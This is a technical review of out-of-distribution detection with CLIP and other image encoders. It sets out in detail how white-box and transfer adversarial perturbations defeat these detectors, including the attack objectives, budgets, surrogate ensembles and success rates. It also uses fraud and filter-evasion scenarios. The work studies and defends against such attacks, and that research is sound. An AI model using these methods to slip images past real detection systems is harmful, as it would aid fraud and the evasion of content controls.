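The main study by Adaloglou and colleagues tested 25 pretrained models, including CLIP encoders, supervised classifiers and networks trained on images without labels. It used four pairs of datasets: ImageNet against ImageNet-O, ImageNet against NINCO, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The study measured each model's ID accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test image by its 20 most similar training images. The detection score was the test image's cosine similarity to the most similar ID training image.

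Among the CLIP models, the two measures rose together almost linearly, with an R² (the share of the variation in AUROC that the fitted line explains) of at least 0.92 on every pair. Models trained on ImageNet without text showed a weaker link on the CIFAR pairs, with an R² of 0.82 against 0.95 for CLIP. Neither measurement used the text encoder or the class names, so this result is about the image vectors rather than zero-shot detection itself.

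Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, found a similar link for zero-shot detection. They ran MCM on 51 zero-shot CLIP models, with the four usual collections and ImageNet-O as OOD sets, and compared these models with 32 fine-tuned CLIP models and 127 ImageNet classifiers. Zero-shot accuracy predicted detection well only among models trained on the same source. Models trained on OpenAI's private collection followed a different trend from those trained on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. At equal accuracy, the OpenAI-trained models were better at detection on three of the five OOD sets. Tu and colleagues conclude that the training source matters more than the number of image-caption pairs.

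Lee and colleagues' results with different encoders suggest the same. Their detector averaged an AUROC of 92.62% with OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and 90.84% with a ViT-B/16 trained on two billion LAION pairs, five times as many as OpenAI used. But a ViT-B/16 may be too small to make use of two billion pairs, and Adaloglou and colleagues also consider this explanation.

Fine-tuning weakens the link between classification accuracy and OOD detection. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k became more accurate, but some detected OOD images less well than zero-shot models. Models that were also fine-tuned on 12,000 ImageNet classes detected OOD images better but were no more accurate.

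Tu and colleagues also tested the effect of natural variation in photographs using ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's validation images by factors such as pose, colour and background. Relative to their overall accuracy, CLIP models did better than ImageNet classifiers on six of ten factors, including shape, texture and object size. They did worse when an object was in an unusual pose or only partly visible. These results apply only to classification, since the detection tests used the ordinary ImageNet validation set.

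### Negative labels in 2026

Adding labels for things outside the task has improved the ImageNet scores more than enlarging the encoder has. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that NegLabel, with a ViT-L/14 encoder and 336-by-336-pixel images, averages an AUROC of 94.77% and an FPR95 of 23.80% over the four collections. NegLabel wrongly accepts 1.12% of the iNaturalist plant images as in-distribution, but 40.46% of the Textures images.

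Xu and colleagues argue that NegLabel picks some of its words badly, because a word can be far from every class name and still be close to an ID photograph. In one example, a picture labelled "Triceratops" matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than its own label. Their method, InterNeg, averages the image vectors of sampled training photographs for each class. It keeps a word only if, for every class, the word lies farther from that average than the class's own name does. During testing, it also turns images it confidently rejects into extra negative text vectors.

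InterNeg cut FPR95 by 3.47 points compared with earlier methods on the four usual datasets. On far-OOD images, it reached an AUROC of 96.74% and an FPR95 of 18.17% on Textures, and 93.69% and 32.30% on OpenImage-O. On NINCO, a near-OOD dataset, its AUROC was 84.16% and its FPR95 was 60.90%. The encoder needs no training, as Xu and colleagues say of the method, but the selection step uses in-distribution images, so the method needs more than the class names.

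Detectors that do well on ImageNet can fail on other datasets. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven detectors on 17 ID datasets, including satellite images, line drawings and handwritten digits. Every detector accepted at least 89% of OOD images on at least one dataset. NegLabel's FPR95 was 13.1 points lower than MCM's on ImageNet, but 6.8 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points higher on the handwritten digits of MNIST. NegLabel had picked almost the same words each time, with 89.5% to 93.0% of them overlapping those for ImageNet. Words that help to rule out photographs of objects do little for digits.

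De la Jara and colleagues attribute other reversals to the fact that MCM ignores a shift in all similarities at once. On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, ID photographs match the whole list of names more strongly than OOD images do. MCM discards that difference and had an FPR95 of 23%, compared with 2% for a detector that uses the largest similarity directly. The paper groups pet breeds with CUB-200, so the builder of the pet recogniser might do better with the simpler score.

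### Noise on the image and changes to the wording

Lee and colleagues made the most direct test of how CLIP-based detection responds to corrupted images. They used ViT-B/16 with their combined list of class names and generic OOD phrases, and corrupted both the ID and the OOD images at increasing severity. The corruptions included Gaussian noise, shot noise (which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor), impulse noise (which turns scattered pixels black or white), and defocus, motion and Gaussian blur.

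AUROC stayed close to its clean-image value for most corruptions, even at the higher severities. Gaussian noise and most blurs had little effect, while impulse noise caused a more noticeable but mostly moderate fall. Lee and colleagues plot these results against severity levels but don't tabulate the falls or state the pixel changes at each level, so the test can't be matched to an attack budget such as 8/255. They call the noise "bounded", meaning only that the noisy picture is still a valid image, which allows much larger changes than an attack budget does.

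Corrupting both sets also means that AUROC can understate the harm noise does. If noise lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking of ID above OOD images doesn't change, so neither does AUROC. But a deployed detector has a fixed threshold, usually set on clean photographs, and would start rejecting noisy pet images.

Rewording the prompts had a larger effect. Lee and colleagues kept the OOD phrases fixed and changed the ID prompts by substituting synonyms, paraphrasing and altering the sentence structure. They then compared the change in AUROC with the average distance between the old and new text vectors. AUROC tended to fall as the distance grew, sometimes substantially, with a correlation of about −0.42. Distance accounts for only about 18% of the variation, so a builder can't tell from distance alone which rewordings will lower AUROC. The paper again plots the results without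 giving a typical size for the fall.

They found that adding "a photo of a pet" to the OOD phrases made detection much worse when the ID classes were breeds, as in the pet recogniser. A photograph of a pug matches that phrase well, so the phrase takes score away from the breed names. The same happened with food, birds and dogs when the phrase named the broad category.

Lee and colleagues describe the text side as vulnerable to manipulation, but their evidence is limited. Their text perturbation test varied the length and vocabulary of the OOD phrases, which they acknowledge is not a direct adversarial attack. Since whoever builds the detector writes the prompts, prompt sensitivity is mainly a setup problem. Prompt choice also affects results on ordinary benchmarks. Ming and colleagues reduced the FPR95 of ViT-L from 38.17% to 35.23% by averaging the text vectors of five prompt templates,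 which worked slightly better than averaging 80. Tu and colleagues also found that five prompts gave better detection than 80 on SUN.

### What sampled images can establish

Benchmarks and noise tests both estimate an average. If a detector accepts 30% of 10,000 photographs, the sampling error is about half a percentage point, so a gap of several points between two detectors on that collection is almost certainly real. The gap is weaker evidence about other collections, as the results of De la Jara and colleagues show, and no evidence about how either detector handles the worst image an attacker could make from any one photograph.

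A budget of 8/255 allows each pixel value up to 17 levels, so there are about 10^185,000 possible images around a single 224-by-224 photograph. An attacker needs only one that the detector gets wrong. A benchmark tests only the original photograph. A noise test adds a few more images, but if the noise is strong, most of them lie outside the budget.

Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find such an image. In the worked example, an attacker raised the lorry's similarity to "boxer" by 0.05. Suppose the attack had a budget of 1/255, the similarity responds linearly to small changes, and every pixel value has an equal effect. Random noise of the same size would then typically shift the similarity by only about 0.00013, which is about 388 times less, as in the single-neuron case.

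The chance that such noise gets even a tenth of the way, raising the similarity by 0.005, is below one in 10^300, so no feasible number of noisy copies would reveal the weakness. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25 levels is plainly visible, but under the same assumptions it typically shifts the similarity by only about 0.003. A detector can therefore pass a test with visible noise and still fail against a change too small to see.

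Real encoders don't respond equally to every pixel value, but even if only one value in a hundred had any effect, the attack would still move the similarity about 39 times as far as the noise. Encoders are also not exactly linear, and this calculation leaves out the harm that heavy noise does by destroying detail the encoder relies on. That harm may be part of why impulse noise lowered AUROC for Lee and colleagues. Blur, unlike random noise, changes neighbouring pixels together, so its effects need not cancel, but nobody chooses it to raise a particular score.

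The link between accuracy and detection has the same limit, because Adaloglou and colleagues fitted it to unaltered photographs. ViT-G was among the best detectors in their comparison, but its MCM AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 fell from 94.2% to 49.5% when they computed perturbations for the CIFAR-10 images, with no cap on the size of the change.

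## Attacks on the detection score with full access to the model

The attack on ViT-G had no size limit, so it doesn't show how small a change is enough to defeat a detector. Fort measured this in January 2022 for a CLIP detector and three detectors built on a fine-tuned classifier. His white-box attack follows the gradient of the detection score, so the attacker needs the class names and the scoring formula as well as the weights. He tested near-OOD detection, with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. Changing each pixel value by at most one level in 255 lowered the CLIP detector's AUROC from 94.68% to below 10%.

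### How Fort ran the attack

Fort took 128 CIFAR-10 test images, none of which should pass as CIFAR-100, and tried to get each detector to accept them. He first enlarged each image from 32 by 32 pixels to the network's input size, which is 384 by 384 for the fine-tuned classifier. The attack then takes 30 sign steps to make the image look more ID. Each step changes every pixel value by 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a thirteenth of one 8-bit level. Fort says that he chose the step size arbitrarily.

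Unlike PGD, Fort's attack has no projection step, so the perturbation can grow with every step, up to 0.009 (about 2.3/255). After each step he recorded the score and the largest change to any value. To get the score at exactly 1/255, he interpolated linearly between the recorded points on either side. He then compared the 128 scores with those of unaltered CIFAR-100 test images.

The CLIP detector had the class names of both datasets and scored an image by its best ID-word similarity minus its best OOD-word similarity. The other three detectors share one vision transformer, ViT-L/16, fine-tuned on labelled CIFAR-100 photographs, and differ only in how they turn its output into a score. The softmax detector takes the largest class probability. The Mahalanobis detector works with the feature vector z that the network computes just before its classification layer. It fits a Gaussian distribution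 to the features of each CIFAR-100 class k, with mean μ_k and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share, and measures the distance

$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

to the nearest class. The inverse of Σ makes a displacement count for more in directions where the features of a class vary little. The relative Mahalanobis detector subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the whole ID set, so an image gains nothing from lying close to the ID set in general. For both detectors, a larger distance means more OOD.

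| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC at 1/255 | Lowest possible FPR95 at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot, both lists of names | 94.68% | below 10% | 89% |
| Fine-tuned ViT-L/16, softmax | 94.28% | 27.48% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned ViT-L/16, Mahalanobis | 97.98% | 41.33% | 56% |
| Fine-tuned ViT-L/16, relative Mahalanobis | 97.11% | 71.84% | 24% |

An AUROC below 10% means that the perturbed CIFAR-10 image scores higher than the clean CIFAR-100 image in more than 90% of pairs. Swapping the detector's ID and OOD labels would not fix it, because it would then accept clean OOD images and reject clean ID ones.

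Fort doesn't report FPR95, but the AUROC gives a lower bound on it, shown in the last column. At the usual threshold, at least 95% of ID images score higher than any OOD image the detector rejects. The share of OOD images it rejects is therefore at most the AUROC divided by 0.95. For CLIP that share is at most 10.5%, so the detector accepts at least 89% of the perturbed images as ID.

Fort also gives single-image examples for the Mahalanobis detector. A perturbation moved a photograph of an airplane from a distance of about 2,800, typical of CIFAR-10, to about 600, where the detector confidently accepts it. Another moved a crab from CIFAR-100 from about 1,000 to about 2,800. The AUROC figures cover only attacks on OOD images, but for CLIP they also apply to the opposite error, because swapping the two lists of names only changes the sign of the score. If CIFAR-10 were the ID set, the same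 perturbed airplane would be an ID image that the detector wrongly rejects, and the AUROC would still be below 10%. Fort and colleagues had found the same symmetry on clean images in 2021, with an AUROC of 94.68% whichever dataset counted as ID.

### How hard the attack searched

The figures at 1/255 come from an early part of the attack. Thirteen steps of 0.0003 add up to slightly less than 1/255 and fourteen to slightly more. Some of the 442,368 values in an enlarged image will almost certainly have moved in the same direction at every step, so the largest change passes 1/255 at the fourteenth step. The rest of the 30 steps therefore do not affect the figures in the table.

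Most values will have moved less. If the gradient's sign at a pixel flips at random from step to step, thirteen steps move that pixel only about 3.6 steps from its starting value, roughly a quarter of the budget. PGD with a limit of 1/255 would hold the furthest-moved values at the limit and keep adjusting the others for as many steps as the attacker chose. The worst case at 1/255 is therefore at least as bad as the table shows, and may be much worse. This matters most for the relative Mahalanobis detector, whose 71.84% might reflect real stability or a score that a short, straight search attacks poorly.

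Results on ordinary classifiers suggest that the search method can make a large difference. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tested detection scores on attacked ImageNet classifiers. With a ResNet-50, four of the scores had an AUROC between 66% and 74% under single-step FGSM, but between 0.12% and 0.21% under PGD. The attacks targeted the classifier's loss, not the detection score, so these numbers don't transfer to Fort's detectors.

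Fort's attack may be stronger than it would be in practice, because he edits the enlarged image just before it enters the network and lets pixel values change by fractions of a level. An attacker who has to save an ordinary 8-bit file can change values only by whole levels, so rounding would undo some of the changes at a budget as small as 1/255. Rounding would matter much less at 4/255 or 8/255.

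The main results hold despite the small sample. With 128 perturbed images, the standard error of each AUROC is at most about 4.4 points, and the gap between CLIP and the next-weakest detector is more than 17 points.

### Is CLIP the least robust?

Fort describes CLIP as by far the least robust technique in his paper. That is a fair description of four detectors on one test, since the softmax detector started from almost the same clean AUROC and fell less far. Input size doesn't explain the gap either. The 2021 experiment with the same clean AUROC of 94.68% used CLIP ViT-B/32, which takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. If Fort used that model again, his attacker had about a third as many values to change on CLIP as on the ViT-L/16, which should have made CLIP harder to attack.

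It doesn't follow that image–text pretraining produces fragile encoders. The comparison changes several things at once:

- The ViT-L/16 had seen labelled photographs of every ID class, while CLIP had only names.
- The two networks probably differ in size as well as in training data.
- The scores differ. The softmax score can't exceed 1, and many clean ID images already sit close to that ceiling, which may make it hard for a perturbed image to overtake them. CLIP's difference score has no ceiling within reach.

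Changing only the scoring rule can affect AUROC under attack more than the gap between CLIP and the softmax detector. On the same ViT-L/16, under the same attack, relative Mahalanobis kept an AUROC 44 points higher than softmax did. Fort's table therefore doesn't show whether CLIP's image encoder is weak or the score he built on it is easy to manipulate. Separating the two would require fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on CIFAR-100 and applying the Mahalanobis scores to it, or attacking several encoders at the same budget and measuring how far their image vectors move.

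The CLIP detector had more information about the OOD images than a zero-shot detector normally would. Fort and colleagues found that CLIP with only the CIFAR-100 names had an AUROC of 69.49% on this test, and that adding the ten CIFAR-10 names raised it to 94.68%. Those ten names described the OOD images exactly, unlike the dictionary words that NegLabel uses. A poor choice of words therefore can't explain the fall to below 10%, and it would be surprising if a detector with less information about the OOD images were more robust.

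The detectors' scores on clean images don't indicate this vulnerability. Fort and colleagues estimated human performance on the same pair of datasets by sorting the images themselves, and got an AUROC of about 96%. Two of the fine-tuned detectors scored higher than that before the attack, but no person would be misled by a change of one level per pixel.

### Ensembles and smaller inputs

Fort found two ways to make the attack less effective, in addition to the relative Mahalanobis score. He tested both only on fine-tuned classifiers, so it is unclear whether they help CLIP.

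The first is to average the scores of two models. Fort used a ViT-L/16 and a hybrid, R50+ViT-L/32, in which a ResNet-50 processes the image before the transformer. Both took 224-by-224 images, and the attacker followed the gradient of the averaged score, so the attack was still fully white-box. The table gives the AUROC at 1/255, and the clean AUROCs are all between 96.9% and 97.9%.

| Score | ViT-L/16 alone | R50+ViT-L/32 alone | Average of both |
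|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 56.14% | 54.94% | 68.67% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 69.82% | 68.53% | 78.64% |

The loss of 9.05 points that Fort's table gives for the best combination, in the bottom right corner, is a misprint. The AUROC fell from 97.69% to 78.64%, a loss of 19.05 points. That is about 70% of what the ViT-L/16 loses alone, whereas 9.05 points would be a third.

The first-order estimate depends on the sum of the absolute pixel gradients, which may explain the gain. If the two models' gradients are equally large but unrelated, they cancel at some pixels when the scores are averaged, and the sum falls to about 71% of its value for one model. With four such models, it would fall to half. Real models trained on similar photographs probably have related gradients, so adding more of them would probably help less than this. Even at its best, the ensemble under attack does worse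 than the roughly 85% that detectors reached on clean images before 2021.

The other remedy is to limit which pixels the attacker controls. In the main experiment, the attacker edits the enlarged image. Fort also ran the attack by backpropagating through the enlargement step, so that the attacker could change only the original 32-by-32 image. That image has 3,072 values, 144 times fewer than the enlarged one. At 1/255, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was then 93.11%, compared with 41.33% in the main experiment, and the relative version's was 90.13%, compared with 71.84%.

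Changing one value in the small image shifts a block of about 12 by 12 values in the large one, all in the same direction, so the attacker can no longer match the sign of the gradient at each value. If the signs within a block are random, the 144 effects add up to only about 12 times a typical one instead of 144 times. This makes the attack about 12 times weaker, in line with the square-root rule for pixel count.

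Fort used 32 perturbed images here instead of 128, which makes the sampling error larger. His figures for the large images are identical to those from the 128-image experiment, so he seems to have carried them over. Sampling error is too small to explain a gap of 52 points, but it could explain the three-point difference between the two Mahalanobis scores. Fort writes that the relative score keeps its advantage at low resolution, or at least does comparably, but in his table it does slightly worse at 1/255.

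The protection holds only if the system, not the attacker, enlarges the image. It loses no detail on CIFAR, because the photographs are already 32 by 32 pixels. Someone who uploads a picture to the pet recogniser normally sends a large photograph and controls every pixel that reaches the network. The builder could first shrink all uploads to 32 by 32, but the recogniser would then have to distinguish dozens of breeds at that resolution.

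### Unrelated images are no safer

In Fort's tests, images that look nothing like the ID classes were no harder to attack than those that resemble them. With SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, as the OOD set, the attack lowered the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC from 99.40% to 34.47%, compared with 41.33% after the attack when CIFAR-10 was the OOD set. The relative version fell from 97.19% to 43.22%, compared with 71.84% for CIFAR-10. Fort calls this weak evidence that far-OOD tasks are more susceptible. The seven-point difference for the plain Mahalanobis score is within sampling error. The difference for the relative score is 29 points, and that score loses most of the advantage it had over the plain score on the near-OOD test.

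Fort didn't report a CLIP result on SVHN, but his other results undercut the assumption that a detector that separates clean images well also withstands attack. The Mahalanobis detector separated clean house numbers from ID photographs almost perfectly. After a perturbation of one intensity level per pixel, it scored the house numbers as more in-distribution than the ID photographs in about two pairs out of three. For the pet recogniser, a lorry might therefore be no harder to pass off as in-distribution than a wolf.

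### Later white-box attacks

The most extensive later test is on a detector that uses CLIP but isn't zero-shot. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) proposed a hardened detector and compared it with eight others, including CATEX, which builds on a CLIP vision transformer and trains on the ID task. Mirzaei and Mathis searched much more thoroughly than Fort, running PGD on the detection score for 1,000 steps from 10 random starting points, with a budget of 8/255 for low-resolution images and 4/255 for high-resolution ones.

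With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as OOD, CATEX's AUROC fell from 85.1% to 4.0%. With the two datasets swapped, it fell from 88.3% to 0.8%. On ImageNet, where the budget was half as large, its AUROC on five OOD sets was 90.5–97.9% before the attack and 0.0–2.0% after. AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks that Mirzaei and Mathis adapted to detection, lowered the two CIFAR AUROCs to 0.3% and 0.0%.

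These figures aren't directly comparable with Fort's, partly because the budget is larger and partly because Mirzaei and Mathis perturbed the ID images to lower their scores as well as the OOD images to raise theirs. Suppose a pug (ID) scores 0.90 and a lorry (OOD) scores 0.50, and the attacker can shift any score by 0.25. Perturbing only the lorry raises its score to 0.75, still below the pug's. Perturbing both puts the lorry at 0.75 and the pug at 0.65, which reverses their order. Perturbing both is therefore a harsher test of whether a detector can rank images at all. Fort's design is closer to the position of the insurance fraudster, who controls one photograph and faces a threshold set on clean images.

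The comparison also doesn't show that CLIP is unusually fragile. CATEX, which uses CLIP, had an AUROC of 2.3% under attack, averaged over 15 pairs of datasets. VOS, DHM and CSI, which use neither CLIP nor adversarial training, averaged 2.8%, 1.6% and 1.5%. But at these attack budgets, every unprotected detector scores so close to zero that a real difference between encoders could not show. Encoders could be ranked only at smaller budgets, such as Fort's 1/255.

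Mirzaei and Mathis tested random corruption on the same detectors. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise on both the ID and the OOD images lowered CATEX from 85.1% to 57.4%, and the attack lowered it to 4.0%. Noise hurt CATEX more than it hurt Lee and colleagues' zero-shot detector on ImageNet, perhaps because CIFAR images are so small. Lee and colleagues' contrast between a robust image side and a fragile text side doesn't hold when an attacker chooses the pixel changes.

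There is little direct evidence on zero-shot scores. Apart from Fort's attack on the two-list CLIP score and the uncapped attack on ViT-G, the main measurement on MCM comes from Inkawhich and colleagues, whose attack moves the image vector without using the class names. As of October 2026, the literature seems to contain no white-box attacks that directly optimize against the score of NegLabel, CLIPN or GL-MCM at a stated budget. The inequalities for a moving image vector apply to NegLabel, and similar ones apply to any score built on cosine similarity, so there is little reason to expect these detectors to be safe. No one has measured how far their AUROC would fall at 1/255 or 8/255.

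Attacks on CLIP's classification are far more common, but they don't show how well the detection score withstands attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, ran PGD, AutoAttack and three other white-box attacks on CLIP-style models to build a detector of tampered images, and they note that work on MCM, CLIPN and negative labels mainly addresses OOD images, not adversarial ones. Their attacks push an image away from its correct class name, which doesn't necessarily change the detection score. For example, if an attack swaps a pug image's similarities to "pug" and "boxer", the classifier answers "boxer", but the MCM score stays the same because it doesn't depend on which name goes with which similarity.

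## Attacks without access to the target model or its labels

Fort's attacker knew the encoder, the class names and the scoring formula. Someone who uploads a picture to the pet recogniser would usually know none of these for certain. Inkawhich and colleagues tested attacks that require less knowledge, computing perturbations on one encoder and applying them to others without using the target's class names. At a budget of 16/255, detectors built on CLIP models that the attacker had not used rejected an average of 89.8% of the attacked pet photographs.

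### Guessing the encoder

On 9 June 2023, Inkawhich and colleagues looked up the ten most downloaded models for zero-shot image classification on Hugging Face. A few had far more downloads than the rest, and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had the most. The two main publishers, OpenAI and LAION, mostly used standard vision transformers. An attacker who guesses the target model from the top of that list and is wrong will probably still face a similar architecture and the same training objective, which makes a transferred perturbation more likely to work. The attacker can also compute one perturbation against several popular models at once.

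This reasoning assumes that the builder uses the encoder as downloaded, either zero-shot or with a small classifier on top. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, tested encoders that had been trained further. They computed perturbations on public image encoders and applied them to fine-tuned copies, using an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. The original DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on images without text, classified 0.2% of the attacked images correctly. A copy fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, classified 10.4% correctly, and a fully fine-tuned copy 92.4%. Two other encoders gave similar results.

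Full fine-tuning therefore made the public weights a poor surrogate for the target, at least for classification. Fine-tuning also requires labelled images and a separate model for each task, which zero-shot detectors are designed to avoid.

### Pushing an image away from where it started

The first attack makes an ID image look OOD. It searches for the perturbation δ within the budget that solves

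$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

where f(x) is the encoder's output for the original image. Inkawhich and colleagues call this Away From Start. For CLIP, f(x) is the vector just before the last linear layer, which maps images into the space they share with text. The attack therefore needs no text encoder and also works on encoders that don't have one.

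The formula doesn't need class names because a high MCM score depends on the image embedding being closer to one class name than to the others. Most directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have little to do with the differences between breed names, so a large movement in an arbitrary direction will usually shrink that gap. Making an out-of-distribution image look in-distribution is harder this way, since moving a lorry's embedding in an arbitrary direction is unlikely to bring it near a breed name.

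At the start of the attack, the unperturbed image has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with itself. This is the maximum, so the gradient is zero and a sign step does not change the image. To get a nonzero gradient, Inkawhich and colleagues resized the image to a random size between 170 and 224 pixels with probability 0.5 at each step. They borrowed this method from earlier work on transfer, where it keeps the perturbation from depending too closely on the details of one model. They also used momentum, which carries the direction of earlier steps into later ones.

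### Transfer between CLIP models

The main experiment used eight CLIP models, three trained by OpenAI (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14) and five by LAION (ViT-B/32, ViT-L/14, ViT-H/14 and two convolutional ConvNeXt models). The four tasks were Oxford-IIIT Pet, Food101 (photographs of dishes), ImageNet-20 and ImageNet-100. For each task, the researchers perturbed every ID test image over 20 steps at 16/255 and scored the perturbed images with MCM on every model. They then averaged the results over the models not used to compute the perturbation.

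The table gives those averages for three choices of source. Each cell shows FNR95, the share of attacked ID images that the detector rejects, followed by AUROC in brackets.

| Task | LAION ViT-H/14 | With LAION ViT-B/32 added | With DINOv2 added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 89.8% (97.9%) | 96.2% (99.1%) | 96.8% (99.2%) |
| Food101 | 91.3% (98.2%) | 97.2% (99.3%) | 97.4% (99.4%) |
| ImageNet-20 | 76.8% (93.6%) | 87.7% (97.0%) | 91.5% (97.9%) |
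| ImageNet-100 | 54.5% (90.0%) | 66.6% (93.6%) | 68.1% (94.4%) |

This AUROC compares clean ID images with attacked ones, so 50% means the attack had no effect and high values mean a strong attack. In Fort's experiments, strong attacks instead gave low AUROCs. Without an attack, FNR95 is 5%, the share of clean ID images that the threshold rejects.

On ImageNet-100, clean photographs outscored attacked ones in 90% of pairs, but the detector rejected only 54.5% of the attacked ones. The threshold is near the bottom of the clean scores, so an image can lose most of its score and still pass.

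The detector's ordinary performance also limits this figure. With ImageNet-100 as the ID set, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 rejects only 48.6% to 75.0% of real OOD photographs, depending on the collection. It rejects 62.7% of ID photographs perturbed using LAION's ViT-H/14, about the same share as for pictures of plants and surface patterns. Food101 has 101 class names and an FNR95 of 91.3%, so the number of names doesn't explain the weakness. ImageNet-100 covers a wider variety of things, so an image pushed away from its own class is probably more likely to land near another class on the list.

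Adding ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14 as a source model raises the average from 91.3% to 96.2% on Pets and from 56.7% to 66.6% on ImageNet-100. These averages cover the six models that are targets in both settings. Without that restriction, the gain on Pets is 6.4 points, because the average for ViT-H/14 alone also includes ViT-B/32, one of the harder models to attack from it. Adding DINOv2 as well raises the average by another 0.6 points on Pets and 1.5 on ImageNet-100. It has a larger effect on classification, cutting accuracy on attacked ImageNet-100 images from 15.3% to 10.4%.

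### Which source transfers best

LAION's ViT-H/14 was the best single source of perturbations in all four tasks, and Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that its size may be the reason. Size can't be the whole explanation, because perturbations from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 caused 53.3% of pet photographs to be rejected, against 84.2% for those from LAION's much smaller ViT-B/32. LAION also supplied most of the targets, which might favour LAION sources, but perturbations from ViT-H/14 worked better on OpenAI's ViT-L/14 (96.0%) than on LAION's ViT-B/32 (81.4%).

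The two hardest targets were the ViT-B/32 models from OpenAI and LAION, which use larger image patches than the others. The ConvNeXt models process images quite differently from a transformer, but perturbations from ViT-H/14 still made them reject over 90% of the pet photographs, so choosing an unusual architecture would not have helped the pet recogniser much.

Guessing the target model correctly did not always help the attacker. The detector built on OpenAI's ViT-B/16 rejected 76.8% of the pet photographs when the attacker computed the perturbation on that same model (a white-box attack), and 93.0% when the attacker computed it on LAION's ViT-H/14. The white-box attack left only 1.2% of the images classified as the right breed, but 23.2% stayed above the detection threshold, so the detector accepted at least 22% of the images under the wrong breed.

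Away From Start has no target class, so some of the images it pushes away from one breed end up near another. An attack that minimized the MCM score would continue until no class name matched the image clearly better than the others. A seller who wants a sales site to overlook a banned dog might accept either outcome, since the site would classify the image as something else or as no known class.

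Inkawhich and colleagues also ran the attacked images through CLIP Interrogator, a tool that searches for a text prompt to match an image's vector. A few prompts changed subject completely, from a red salamander to a painting of a cat and from a train to a pile of luggage. Most kept their subject but became vaguer or mentioned texture, with hamburgers and pizzas described as fractals. NegLabel's negative labels might include such words, in which case it would probably reject many of the attacked photographs too, but the experiments covered only MCM.

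### From CLIP to DINOv2 and SWAG

Inkawhich and colleagues then attacked DINOv2, which is trained only on images, and SWAG, which is trained with weak labels from the web. These encoders can't compare an image with class names, so the researchers trained either a logistic regression (a linear head) or a nearest-neighbour classifier on the labelled Pets photographs and used the largest class probability as the detection score. This is no longer zero-shot detection, but the results are evidence about how far the encoders' outputs move under attack.

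| Source of the perturbation | DINOv2, linear | DINOv2, nearest-neighbour | SWAG, linear | SWAG, nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 and ViT-B/32 | 79.2% | 47.8% | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| A smaller DINOv2 | 92.7% | 57.8% | 75.9% | 44.4% |
| A smaller SWAG | 45.9% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 58.1% |
| Both CLIPs and the smaller DINOv2 | 95.5% | 65.5% | 91.6% | 74.2% |

Perturbations from two CLIP models worked better on SWAG than those from a smaller SWAG model. On DINOv2, the CLIP perturbations were weaker than those from a smaller DINOv2 model, but they still made the linear-head detector reject 79.2% of the attacked pet photographs. The researchers did not expect this, because the three kinds of training have so little in common. They suggest that the encoders may represent images in partly similar ways.

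They conclude that combining different kinds of encoder always makes a better source. The table mostly supports this, but adding DINOv2 to the two CLIP models slightly weakened the attack on SWAG with the nearest-neighbour head, from 76.7% to 74.2%.

The nearest-neighbour heads are less safe than they look, because their score is only the share of the nearest training photographs that agree on a breed. An attacked pug whose neighbours are all boxers therefore gets the maximum score. When the attack was made on the smaller DINOv2, the nearest-neighbour detector on the larger one accepted 42.2% of the attacked images. Only 3.7% of all the attacked images got the right breed, so the detector accepted at least 38.5% of them under a wrong one.

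### Smaller budgets

All of these figures come from a budget of 16/255, which is 16 times the 1/255 at which Fort brought a CLIP detector's AUROC below 10%. Inkawhich and colleagues also varied the budget, using Pets and perturbations from LAION's ViT-H/14 and ViT-B/32 together. They attacked ViT-H/14 itself, LAION's ViT-L/14 and the larger ConvNeXt. The attack needed roughly half the budget on ViT-H/14, the white-box target, to do the damage it did to the other two at 16/255. ViT-L/14 degraded at smaller budgets than ConvNeXt did. At 8/255 the attack still severely damaged all three. The paper plots these results but does not tabulate them.

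Another plot suggests that the attack starts to fail when the perturbation is small. Inkawhich and colleagues projected the vectors of clean and attacked ImageNet-20 photographs onto a plane, with ViT-H/14 as the white-box model and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as the target. At 4/255 the attacked images still lay among the clean ones, even for the white-box model. They formed a separate cluster at 8/255 for the white-box model and at 16/255 for the target. A projection to two dimensions can distort distances, so this is a rough guide. But it fits the idea that a general push on the vectors needs a larger perturbation than an attack on the score, which uses the whole budget on the few directions that matter to the detector.

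*Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) allows a cleaner comparison on a different task, detecting AI-generated images. Each detector combined a frozen public encoder with a small trained classifier, and the attacker knew the encoder but not the classifier. With CLIP as the encoder and a perturbation budget of 8/255, pushing an image's vector away from its original position fooled the detector on 50% of the images it had previously got right. Training a stand-in for the hidden classifier and attacking through that raised the figure to 100%.

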